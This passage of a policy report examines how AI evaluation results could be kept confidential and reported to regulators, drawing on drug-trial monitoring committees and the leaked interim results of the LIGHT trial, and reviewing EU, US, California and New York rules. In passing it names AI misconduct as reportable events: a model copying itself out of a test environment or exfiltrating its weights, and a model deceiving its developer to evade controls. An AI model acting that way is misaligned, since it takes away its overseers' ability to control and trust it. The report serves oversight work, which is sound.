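Testers can reduce many of these problems by depositing a dated plan for the test with someone else before they see any results. For an AI evaluation, this registered plan would name the tasks and their order, the prompts, the token budget, the number of runs, the scoring rule, when anyone will look at the data, and the score that will trigger action. It should also say how testers will treat crashed runs and unreadable answers, since they could easily change a score by discarding these later.

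Gringras calls registration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". His own study shows that a registered plan need not prevent corrections. After registering his, he realised that his sycophancy questions did not measure sycophancy. He registered an addendum with a new benchmark and kept the old questions as a control, so readers can see what changed and why.

Ordinary preregistration works because the data do not exist yet. With an existing AI model, a researcher can weaken this protection by trying many versions of a test and then registering the one that worked. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the test for a model that has not been released yet. They tried 11 setups on tasks where they knew the true answer, such as detecting AI-written text in scientific reviews from 2020, which people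 had presumably written. In about 73% of cases, a setup that gave a false result on one model did not do so on the next. In a preregistered follow-up on a new model, six of seven misleading setups no longer gave a false result.

A developer could likewise register its plan before the final checkpoint exists. The protection would probably be weaker than in these experiments, because the developer can try out setups on earlier checkpoints of the same model, and a setup that inflates the results of one checkpoint is likely to inflate those of the next.

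Testers state what they intend to do in a plan and record what they did in a run log. The log lists every run, including abandoned ones, with the time, checkpoint, settings and score. A regulator can correct for a score being the lowest of five only if they know that it is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends going further and permanently publishing every score, with no right to withdraw it. Under an embargo, the full log could go to the regulator first and to the public later.

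A cryptographic commitment lets a developer keep a plan or log private at first and later prove that it has not been altered. The developer runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint, and gives the fingerprint to the regulator. When the developer later hands over the file, the regulator computes the fingerprint again and compares the two. Changing even one character would produce a different fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to construct another file with the same one. If a plan is short enough to guess, the developer should add a random string to it before hashing.

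*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) used a related method. The researchers stored their predictions and pass criteria in a version-control system, where any later change would be visible. If they found a flaw after running an experiment, they did not edit the original file.

A fingerprint shows only that a file is unchanged, so a developer could still leave runs out of the log, or commit to five plans and reveal only the one that gave the best result. To prevent this, the regulator could accept only one plan for each evaluation and require the developer to register each run before it starts. The developer could still do practice runs in secret unless someone outside the company ran the tests or checked its computing records.

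Finally, every score needs an exact version number. The physics researchers' software compared the model's identifier with the expected one after every request and stopped if they differed. Arena requires a developer that wants an early score on its public leaderboard to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Public records are much less precise. Reuel and colleagues found that the same model could appear under several names, and that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairings they examined had results from only one party, so most public scores have no second result to compare them with.

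A strict plan could make elicitation worse if testers felt unable to try a promising prompt they thought of halfway through. They can avoid this by completing the planned runs, then exploring freely and logging every extra attempt. A verified success in those attempts would count as evidence that the model can do the task, but the reported success rate would still come from the planned runs.

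## Interim drug trial results shown to a regulator in confidence

Drug companies sometimes give a regulator unfinished trial results in confidence, and the regulator relies partly on them to decide whether the company may sell the drug. Exit polls involve no such exchange, so drug trials are the closer precedent for AI evaluations. Drug trials also show how to keep early results from a company with money at stake, since the company does not know how well its drug is doing for most of a trial.

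### Who sees the data during a trial

In a typical large trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or to a placebo, a pill that looks the same but has no active ingredient. Neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which. The sponsor, the company responsible for the trial, may know that 100 patients have had heart attacks, but it can't tell how many of them were on the drug without the codes that link each patient to a treatment.

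An independent data monitoring committee sees that comparison while the trial is running. The sponsor sets up the committee, usually choosing doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician. Separate statisticians use the codes to prepare its tables. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024), the committee's main responsibility is to recommend whether the sponsor should continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor then decides which to do.

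In *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises sponsors to withhold interim data from their own staff, the doctors running the trial and everyone else outside the committee and its statisticians. The FDA makes an exception for safety data needed to care for patients.

The FDA lists a newer version, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), as a draft that is not yet in effect. Under the draft, committees would keep separate minutes for open and closed sessions, and the FDA could request the minutes after the trial, according to Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*. So the regulator normally waits for the results too.

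The FDA explained the reasons for secrecy in a 2014 Federal Register notice. Doctors who knew the early results might recruit different patients, treat them differently or report side effects less objectively. A sponsor might also need to change the trial's plan halfway through, for example to count hospital visits for chest pain as well as heart attacks. The change could be sensible, but if the sponsor knew it would help the drug, nobody could later work out how far that knowledge had influenced the decision.

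### Approving a drug while its trial continues

Ordinary drug trials are too small to reveal a modest increase in heart attacks or strokes, but waiting for a large enough trial can delay a useful drug by years. After an advisory committee discussed the problem in 2008, the FDA adopted a compromise for diabetes drugs. It set two thresholds for the risk ratio, which is the risk on the drug divided by the risk without it.

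Before applying for approval, a company should show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for this ratio is below 1.8. If the data do not also rule out a ratio of 1.3, the company generally has to do so after approval. It can use one large trial for both, testing the first threshold in a planned interim analysis and the second with the full results.

Keeping interim trial results confidential conflicts with the FDA's legal duty to publish a summary of the safety and effectiveness data behind each drug approval. If the trial is still running when the FDA approves the drug, publishing the summary could damage the trial.

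The FDA disclosed only part of the interim results for the diabetes drug alogliptin. It announced that the trial had ruled out a heart risk above the first threshold, and it released information unrelated to heart risk. It withheld the estimated risk, the confidence interval and the number of heart problems until it had reviewed the final report and acted on it.

On 11 August 2014 the FDA held a public hearing on the practice. The agency asked which findings would do the most damage if they were disclosed, whether doctors could manage knowing only that a drug had met the standard, and whether anyone could run a new large trial if disclosure ended the first one.

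BioCentury's *FDA discusses interim disclosure in CV outcomes trials* (2014) reports that participants agreed it would be safe to announce whether a drug had met the standard. But they thought publishing the estimates could slow recruitment, bias the trial or make its results impossible to interpret. One proposal was to restrict the data to a walled-off group of company employees. Another, reported in Pink Sheet's *CV Trial Interim Data Disclosures Need FDA Guidance*, was for the monitoring committee to tell the FDA or the sponsor only that the trial had excluded a given level of risk.

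Because of this secrecy, doctors and patients must decide about a drug without seeing some of the evidence behind its approval. Before the hearing, a member of an Oxford group that works to improve clinical trials told Scientific American that there had been little discussion of the secrecy and that there should be much more.

### The LIGHT trial

One of these arrangements was already failing by the time of the hearing. Orexigen Therapeutics, a small American company, had combined two existing drugs, naltrexone and bupropion, in a weight-loss pill called Contrave. Because the pill slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate, the FDA required a heart-safety trial before approving it. The trial, called LIGHT, randomly assigned 8,910 overweight or obese patients to the pill or a placebo. Its results appeared in *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen,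 Wolski and colleagues, 2016).

The researchers counted patients who had a non-fatal heart attack, had a non-fatal stroke or died of cardiovascular disease. They compared the groups using the hazard ratio, which is roughly the event rate on the drug divided by the rate on placebo. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 favours the drug. The full trial needed 378 events to test whether it could rule out a ratio of 1.4. For approval, it had to rule out a ratio of 2.0 after about 87 events.

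The number of events determines how much an early result can establish. With a events in one group and b in the other, an approximate 95% interval for the hazard ratio (HR) is

ln(HR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)

converted back from logarithms. With 87 events split about evenly, the estimate can be as high as 1.31 and still rule out 2.0. This is a lenient test by design, since its purpose was only to exclude a large danger.

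The biostatistician Thomas Fleming chaired the six-member monitoring committee. Under the trial's data access plan, the committee would give the first analysis to a small team at Orexigen. That team would use it to apply for approval and take no further part in the trial. The company's business leaders and the academics running the trial would not see it. The FDA agreed to keep the analysis confidential until the trial ended.

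The committee handed over the analysis in November 2013. There had been 59 events on placebo and 35 on the drug, for a hazard ratio of 0.59 (confidence interval 0.39 to 0.90). This easily ruled out a doubling of risk. It also looked like a 41% reduction in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, which would have been very valuable to the company if real.

### How the secrecy failed

The results spread inside the company and among its partners long before they reached the public. Investors later sued Orexigen and its executives, and Judge Tashima's opinion in *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (2018) sets out their allegations, which the court had not tested. More than 100 people with a financial interest in the trial allegedly knew the results. According to the complaint, FDA officials met with the company about the leak in June 2014 and reminded it that the early figures were very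 uncertain and likely to change. Less than a month later, an executive filed a patent application that contained those figures.

The FDA approved the drug on 10 September 2014 and said publicly that far more people had learned the interim results than the application required. Because of this breach, the agency would not accept LIGHT as proof that the drug met the stricter threshold of 1.4, although it encouraged the company to finish the trial. The trial had thus lost its main regulatory purpose before the public knew about the 41%.

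The public learned of the interim results on 3 March 2015, when the patent office published the application. According to the complaint, Orexigen had asked it to do so. The company also described the results in a filing to the US securities regulator. Its shares closed at $7.64 that day, up 32% from $5.79 the day before.

By coincidence, the monitoring committee's halfway analysis was completed on the same day. It had 192 events, and most of the apparent benefit had gone. Nissen and colleagues report the results at three points:

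| Share of planned events | Events on placebo | Events on the drug | Hazard ratio | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 59 | 35 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.90 (95%) |
| 50% | 102 | 90 | 0.88 | 0.57 to 1.34 (99.7%) |
| 64%, when the trial ended | 124 | 119 | 0.95 | 0.65 to 1.38 (99.7%) |

The later intervals use a 99.7% level to allow for repeated looks at the data. By the formula above, a 95% interval at the halfway point would run from about 0.66 to 1.17, which is still compatible with no effect.

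Subtracting the first row from the last gives 65 events on placebo and 84 on the drug after the first analysis, so the drug group did worse for the rest of the trial. That difference could also be chance, since a rough 95% interval for the ratio of drug to placebo events in that period runs from 0.93 to 1.79.

The details of the first analysis already gave reason for caution. Nineteen patients on placebo had died of cardiovascular disease, against five in the drug group. But most of that gap came from patients who had stopped taking their pills, 12 of whom had died this way in the placebo group and one in the drug group. A drug is unlikely to protect people who no longer take it. Readers could not see this pattern from the 41% figure in the patent.

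According to the complaint, the committee of academics that ran the trial told Orexigen on 26 March that the benefit had disappeared, and voted to stop the trial. On 8 May an executive told investors that the trial was continuing. Four days later the committee's chairman, the cardiologist Steven Nissen, announced that the trial had been halted and released some of the halfway results. Orexigen replied that it could not comment because most of its managers had not seen the halfway data. The appeals court let part of the investors' case proceed.

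Nissen told TCTMD, a cardiology news site, that the committee had not wanted to stop the trial but felt it had no choice. The committee published the halfway figures because it feared doctors would prescribe the drug to protect the heart. An AI embargo would similarly need a rule letting the regulator publish a correction if a developer leaked only its favorable results.

### What the failure cost

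The FDA got a correct answer from the early result to its question, whether the drug doubled the risk. The drug did not appear to do so at any of the three points, so the approval did not depend on the apparent benefit that later vanished. The damage came from using the same number to judge whether the drug protected the heart. If the committee had told Orexigen only that the trial had ruled out a ratio of 2.0, the company would have had no 41% figure to put in a patent.

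Under that solution, the FDA would have to approve a drug without showing the company the evidence for its own application. If the agency had also received only a yes or no, its reviewers could not have checked the deaths among patients who had stopped treatment. It would be better to send the regulator the full data and the company only the yes or no.

LIGHT ended without an answer to its main question. The upper end of the final interval happened to be 1.38, just under the threshold of 1.4, but Nissen and colleagues would not count this as success. The plan did not allow the trial to stop early for meeting that threshold. Most patients had also stopped taking their pills within a year, which makes a harmful drug look more like a placebo. Counting only events in patients who were on treatment raised the upper end to 1.87.

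In 2025 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) concluded that the drug's benefits still outweighed its risks, but that its heart safety beyond 12 months remained uncertain. According to EMA's *Mysimba* (the drug's European brand name), a replacement trial should report in 2028. LIGHT enrolled its last patients in January 2013 and was planned to treat them for two to four years, so the replacement's results would come more than a decade after LIGHT's were expected.

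Joshua Sharfstein and Bruce Psaty warned in an editorial, quoted in AJMC's *Results and Lessons From the Abandoned LIGHT Study*, that more breaches might force the FDA to demand full safety studies before approval. They wrote that early approval was "a carefully drawn compromise, not an entitlement". An AI regulator with the power to delay releases could make a similar threat by offering faster decisions based on partial results only to developers that kept those results confidential.

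### Live results for the regulator

The FDA has since begun testing something closer to the AI proposal. In April 2026 it announced two cancer trials, run by AstraZeneca and Amgen, that would report safety signals and agreed outcomes to the agency as they happened. It had already received data from the AstraZeneca trial through a technology company, Paradigm Health. Both are early-phase trials, which often aim to find a safe dose. The agency planned a wider pilot for later that year.

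The lawyers Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026), in *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, ask how the FDA could discuss a worrying signal with a sponsor that is not supposed to know the results. They also point out that checking the data continuously can produce false alarms, and that FDA reviewers often run analyses that were not in the trial's plan. The FDA would be doing much of a monitoring committee's work, and it might know more about a trial than the company legally responsible for it.

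The project also lost its two most visible supporters early on. Schell reported in *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot* that FDA commissioner Marty Makary and chief AI officer Jeremy Walsh had both left by June. It is too soon to know whether live reporting improves decisions, but the project does show that sending unfinished results straight to a regulator is technically possible, even across several hospitals.

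### Why an AI developer is harder to keep in the dark

A drug trial's sponsor can remain unaware of the interim result because it exists only as a comparison between two groups, and other people hold the codes that show which patients are in which group. An AI evaluation has no such codes, and the record of a single run can show that a model broke into a test network. Developers usually run the tests themselves, so they see each result before anyone else does.

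The reasons for secrecy also differ. Patients and doctors who hear that a drug works may behave differently and spoil the rest of the trial, and recruiting another 8,910 people would be expensive. A model does not normally change its answers because its early scores have leaked, and testers can run the suite again unless the questions have leaked too. The main scientific reason for hiding early AI scores is therefore to prevent the developer from choosing among runs or adjusting the model to fit the test.

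Withholding partial results would hurt an AI developer more than it hurts a drug company. A drug company can't change the pill halfway through a trial and still call it the same trial, so it loses little by waiting. A developer can often reduce a dangerous flaw before release, so withholding the result would delay the repair.

Stopping an AI evaluation would also achieve less than stopping a drug trial. If a trial's monitoring committee finds clear harm, it can recommend an immediate halt, and the patients stop taking the drug. LIGHT's committee had a rule for this, with formal checks for benefit or harm at 50% and 75% of the planned events. But stopping an AI evaluation removes no danger if the developer's staff are already using the model or its release goes ahead. An evaluator with comparable power would need authority over internal use or release, which goes far beyond control of a test.

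### Giving an outside evaluator sole custody

An outside evaluator could still keep some results from a developer by writing a private set of tasks, running them on computers the developer can't observe, and giving the scores only to the regulator until an agreed date. The developer would continue its own tests as usual. But it couldn't report only the best of five runs on the private set, or time the release to follow a good score, because it wouldn't know the scores.

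The regulator would also gain a check on the developer's figures. It could ask the developer to submit its results on similar tasks before the developer and the evaluator saw each other's results. If the developer reported a 20% success rate and the evaluator found 50%, the developer might have elicited the model's abilities poorly or left out its worst runs. If the developer's rate were higher, the evaluator might have set the model up badly. The regulator would have to investigate before drawing a conclusion, but it would not know to do so without both figures.

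Letting only one party hold the scores achieves little if the developer can read the tests. When an evaluator uses a model through the developer's servers, the developer may be able to record every question and answer and calculate the score itself. To prevent this, the evaluator would need a copy of the model on its own secured computers, or a way to verify that the developer does not log its queries. Developers have good reason to resist handing over a copy, since a stolen model could be worth far more than a leaked score.

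The evaluator may also need the developer's help to get the best out of a new model, and could get it by holding separate open and closed sessions, as a trial's monitoring committee does. In open sessions, the evaluator could discuss crashed runs, computing budgets and software settings with the developer's engineers. It would keep scores and task content for closed sessions with the regulator. Some information would still escape, because an engineer who hears which tools keep crashing can guess what the tasks involve.

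Even a yes or no answer would give the developer some information, so the regulator would have to limit how many checkpoints a developer could submit. The developer could also infer a bad result from the regulator's behaviour, for example if the regulator suddenly asked for stronger safeguards.

For these reasons, sole custody suits a small, private part of the testing better than the whole campaign. It would also need an exception like the FDA's for safety data needed to protect patients. Before testing began, the evaluator, the regulator and the developer could agree in writing which findings would end the secrecy, such as a model copying itself out of a test environment. If one occurred, the evaluator would tell the developer immediately and accept that this part of the test was no longer blind.

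## Rules for sending evaluation results to regulators

Neither the EU nor the United States clearly requires an AI developer to send a regulator its evaluation scores while testing is under way. In the EU, the scores for a new model are due when the model goes on the market, but they can arrive up to three weeks later. The US government can test a model before release if the developer agrees. California comes closest to requiring early results, because large developers must regularly send the state confidential summaries of some risk assessments.

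### The EU's Model Report and its interim version

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most advanced general-purpose models, meaning large-scale harms such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to do this, and companies that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has the official text and lists the signatories, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

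The reporting rules are in that chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signatories send a Model Report on each such model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. Measure 7.7 requires the company to send the report by the time it places the model on the market. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires.

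Under Measure 7.3, the full report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, and explain the tasks, the scoring and how the testers elicited the model's abilities. It must also compare scores across model versions and test settings, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A developer that ran a test five times and reported only the lowest score would therefore break the Code, but the AI Office would struggle to notice this without a log of every run.

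Measure 7.7 also lets a company deliver the report up to 15 business days late, on two conditions. The AI Office must consider the company to be acting in good faith, and the company must send an interim Model Report without delay. The interim report needs only two of the five parts:

| Part of the Model Report | Full report | Interim report |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the model (Measure 7.1) | Required | Not required |
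| Reasons for proceeding (7.2) | Required | Required |
| Evaluation results and risk analysis (7.3) | Required | Not required |
| Reports by external evaluators (7.4) | Required where available | Not required |
| Changes in the risk landscape (7.5) | Required | Required |

The reasons for proceeding include why the company considers the risks acceptable and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Changes in the risk landscape are developments that could affect how companies manage risk more widely. One of the Code's examples is a model whose chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, has become harder for people to read.

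If a model goes on the market on 1 March 2027, the AI Office could receive the developer's justification that day and the test scores on 22 March, after three weeks of public use. With an interim Model Report, the AI Office gets the developer's conclusion before the numbers, whereas readers of a midday exit poll get numbers before anyone can draw a firm conclusion from them. A careful developer would probably cite some scores in its justification, but the Code does not require it to.

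One argument for the delay is that hurried scores are often wrong, and three weeks gives the company time to check them. But the company could send provisional scores and label them as such, as it already must with facts about accidents. After a serious incident, signatories send an initial report within a fixed time of learning that their model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
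- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the developer's systems
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm, for example to health or property

If the company does not yet know something, it says so in the report. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Evaluation results could follow the same pattern, with a first report that lists the tests still to run.

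The Code does give the AI Office some information before a launch. Each signatory must settle its Framework, a document describing how it manages risk, at least two weeks before it places the model on the market, and give the AI Office access within five business days of settling it. The Framework estimates when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its existing ones. Signatories must also run lighter evaluations throughout development, but no measure requires them to send those results to the AI Office as they come in.

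### Confidentiality and enforcement in the EU

Article 78 of the AI Act covers information that companies send under the Code. It requires the Commission, and everyone else who applies the Act, to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and ongoing inspections. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

Article 78 sets no end date for confidentiality. Under the EU's founding treaties, officials must keep professional secrets even after they leave their jobs. An official who leaked a Model Report could face disciplinary action, but Article 78 contains no penalty of its own.

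The duty of confidentiality applies to the recipients, so the developer can still publish its own scores at any time, whereas an exit poll embargo restricts the organisations that paid for the data. Under the Code, signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports as necessary, so the public may learn the main findings without seeing everything the AI Office sees.

The AI Act obligations that the Code covers have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), enforcement was to begin a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has therefore been able to demand documents, evaluate new models itself and restrict their sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are for breaking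 the Act, since the Code is voluntary.

These powers may not cover partial results. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission might have trouble demanding a model's scores while it is still being tested. The Code supports the opposite view, because its signatories accept that they should assess risks throughout development, but a company can leave the Code.

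### Early access under Executive Order 14409

In the United States, the government gets early access to the model instead of the developer's results. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It directed several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models".

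The order also called for a voluntary framework with three functions. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it "to other trusted partners". They can also help the government choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

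The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government's access could begin on 1 September, two months before the public release.

Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity and nondisclosure, which the order leaves the framework to set. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, secured the short window and kept the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory.

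Because officials run the classified tests themselves, they may know a result that the developer does not. The order directs them to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Like a drug trial's monitoring committee, the officials are outsiders who hold the results, although their tests cover only cyber abilities. The government could withhold results the developer needs to fix a flaw, and the order sets no deadline for sharing them.

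Because the scores are classified, the EU's AI Office could also lack one of the most relevant cyber results. The EU Code permits redactions that national security law requires, so an American developer that knew its NSA score might have to leave it out of its Model Report.

The order built on earlier agreements. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give it access to major new models before and after release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) notes that the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The letter recommends that the government select developers, rather than individual models, for review, because a system's abilities also depend on its scaffolding and computing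 power. A rule based on one model's score could miss a dangerous combination of model, scaffolding and computing power.

It is debatable how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's export control agency gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The agency had not used its export control powers this way before. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that is suing for the framework, describes the episode. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for an undisclosed group of trusted partners, and the agency lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to government-vetted partners.

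The government could thus stop a release without relying on the order. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model would have to consider that refusing might lead to such a directive.

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further pledge at the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The pledge calls for independent audits and for a board-level committee at each company to review internal reports on its controls, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The White House did not announce a way to enforce the pledge, and Duball mentions no duty to send evaluation results to the government.

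### The finished framework and the lawsuit over its secrecy

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, The Next Web reported. On 4 August the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to Forlini's (2026) *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The public could not read it, and one official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

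Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended those meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered model is a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps to itself) with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed access logs and limits on employees' access. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) added that it was unclear who the trusted partners were, or whether they could include foreign governments.

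Of these rules, the limits on employees come closest to the exit poll quarantine. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) suggested that they might apply to the developer's own staff. If so, they would make it harder for a developer to rerun tests or adjust the model to pass them during the review. They could also delay fixes for any flaws the government found and prevent the engineers who know the model best from helping testers elicit its abilities.

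On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of participating companies and the programme's legal basis. It sued four federal bodies on 1 September, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. It argued that the order had classified only the benchmarking method, and that the government had already shown the framework to private companies.

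In mid-September the government released 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Protect Democracy then agreed with the government on a narrower request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The refusal came despite the September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

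Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with the refusal. It lists:

- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July 2026
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority
- 28 records totalling 46 pages, mostly emails, telling AI developers which trusted partners could use a covered model before release

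The last group dates from 25 June to 17 September. The government was therefore already clearing partners before it had finished the framework.

The government relied on four exemptions in the Act, which protect national security, information covered by other secrecy laws, confidential business information, and internal government advice. It cited all of them except the business exemption for the framework itself. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, but the official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the remark may have been careless. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November.

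One of the secrecy laws the government cited is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. It is an unstable basis for long-term secrecy because, according to Protect Democracy, Congress let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 and then renewed it only for short periods.

### Whether the secrecy favours large developers

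Defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and said the framework is still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). The security argument is strongest for the benchmark. A developer that knew the questions could train its model on them, and one that knew the threshold could aim to score just below it. Hackers could also use a list of trusted partners to decide where to look for a copy of an unreleased model.

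These reasons apply much less to the procedure, such as how a developer asks for a review or which agency conducts it. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Ongoing changes to the framework are also a weak reason to hide it, since agencies often publish drafts and revise them, as the FDA did with its advice on monitoring committees.

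Exit poll rules are public, whereas few people outside the government and the largest AI companies can read the rules for reviewing a frontier model. American news organisations keep the midday figures secret but disclose who may see them and when they will be released. A voter who dislikes a publication ban can read the statute and challenge it in court, as Paul Bryan did in Canada.

On 9 September, 28 organisations from the left and right asked President Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may need to withhold some parts. It argues that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and could lead to regulatory capture, where an industry controls its regulator. It adds that members of Congress need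 to see the framework while they write AI laws.

Access appears to have been unequal. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the White House had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions. A company that has read the framework can prepare a secure environment and plan its launch around a month of testing, but a smaller rival approaching the frontier may not know whether its model is covered. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) quoted a source who summed up the definition of a covered model as, in effect, "you know what I mean".

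The framework could help or hurt makers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people, that the framework would not apply to them. The exemption would spare them the delay and the limits on staff access. But Fortune reported that some fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The exemption would also cover the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. In August The Daily Signal reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

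Nobody appears to have measured whether the secrecy has caused any company to lose customers or delayed a release. The critics still have the better argument about the procedure, because publishing it would remove the unequal access without revealing any test questions.

### State reporting laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of any outside evaluators, so the state and the public get these results at the same time.

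The company may redact the published version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 also creates a confidential channel for large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers must send these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set themselves. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

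This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring early results. A company's staff may use a model for months before its release, so the state could learn of a danger before the public knows anything about the model. But the company sends a summary rather than the scores, and can probably wait until an assessment is complete. A model that staff are only testing might not be covered.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out, so even an alarming score on such a test does not trigger a report.

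The incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The office may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, and from 2027 it must publish a yearly report on incidents with identifying details removed. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation, such as failing to file a report or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

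New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. This deadline is much shorter than California's usual 15 days, but both apply to incidents, not unfinished evaluations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish annual reports. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

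Protect Democracy argues in its memorandum that California legislators were voting on AI standards without having seen the federal framework. Josh Becker, a California state senator, gave a declaration in support of the group's lawsuit.

### How the rules compare

| Rules | Are partial results covered? | Who must stay silent | When the silence ends | Penalty for a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: full Model Report | No, results are due when the model goes on the market | The AI Office and others applying the AI Act | No set date | Disciplinary action for officials; Article 78 has no penalty of its own |
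| EU Code: interim Model Report | No, it gives reasons without requiring results | The same | No set date | The same |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Possibly, since the government can test a model still under development | People cleared to see classified results; the other terms are secret | No published date | Prison for leaking classified information; the other terms are secret |
| California SB 53 | Partly, through summaries of risks from internal use | No general duty, but the state can refuse public records requests | No set date | None specific to leaks |
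| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | No, it covers incidents and published frameworks | No general duty on developers | No set date | None specific to leaks |

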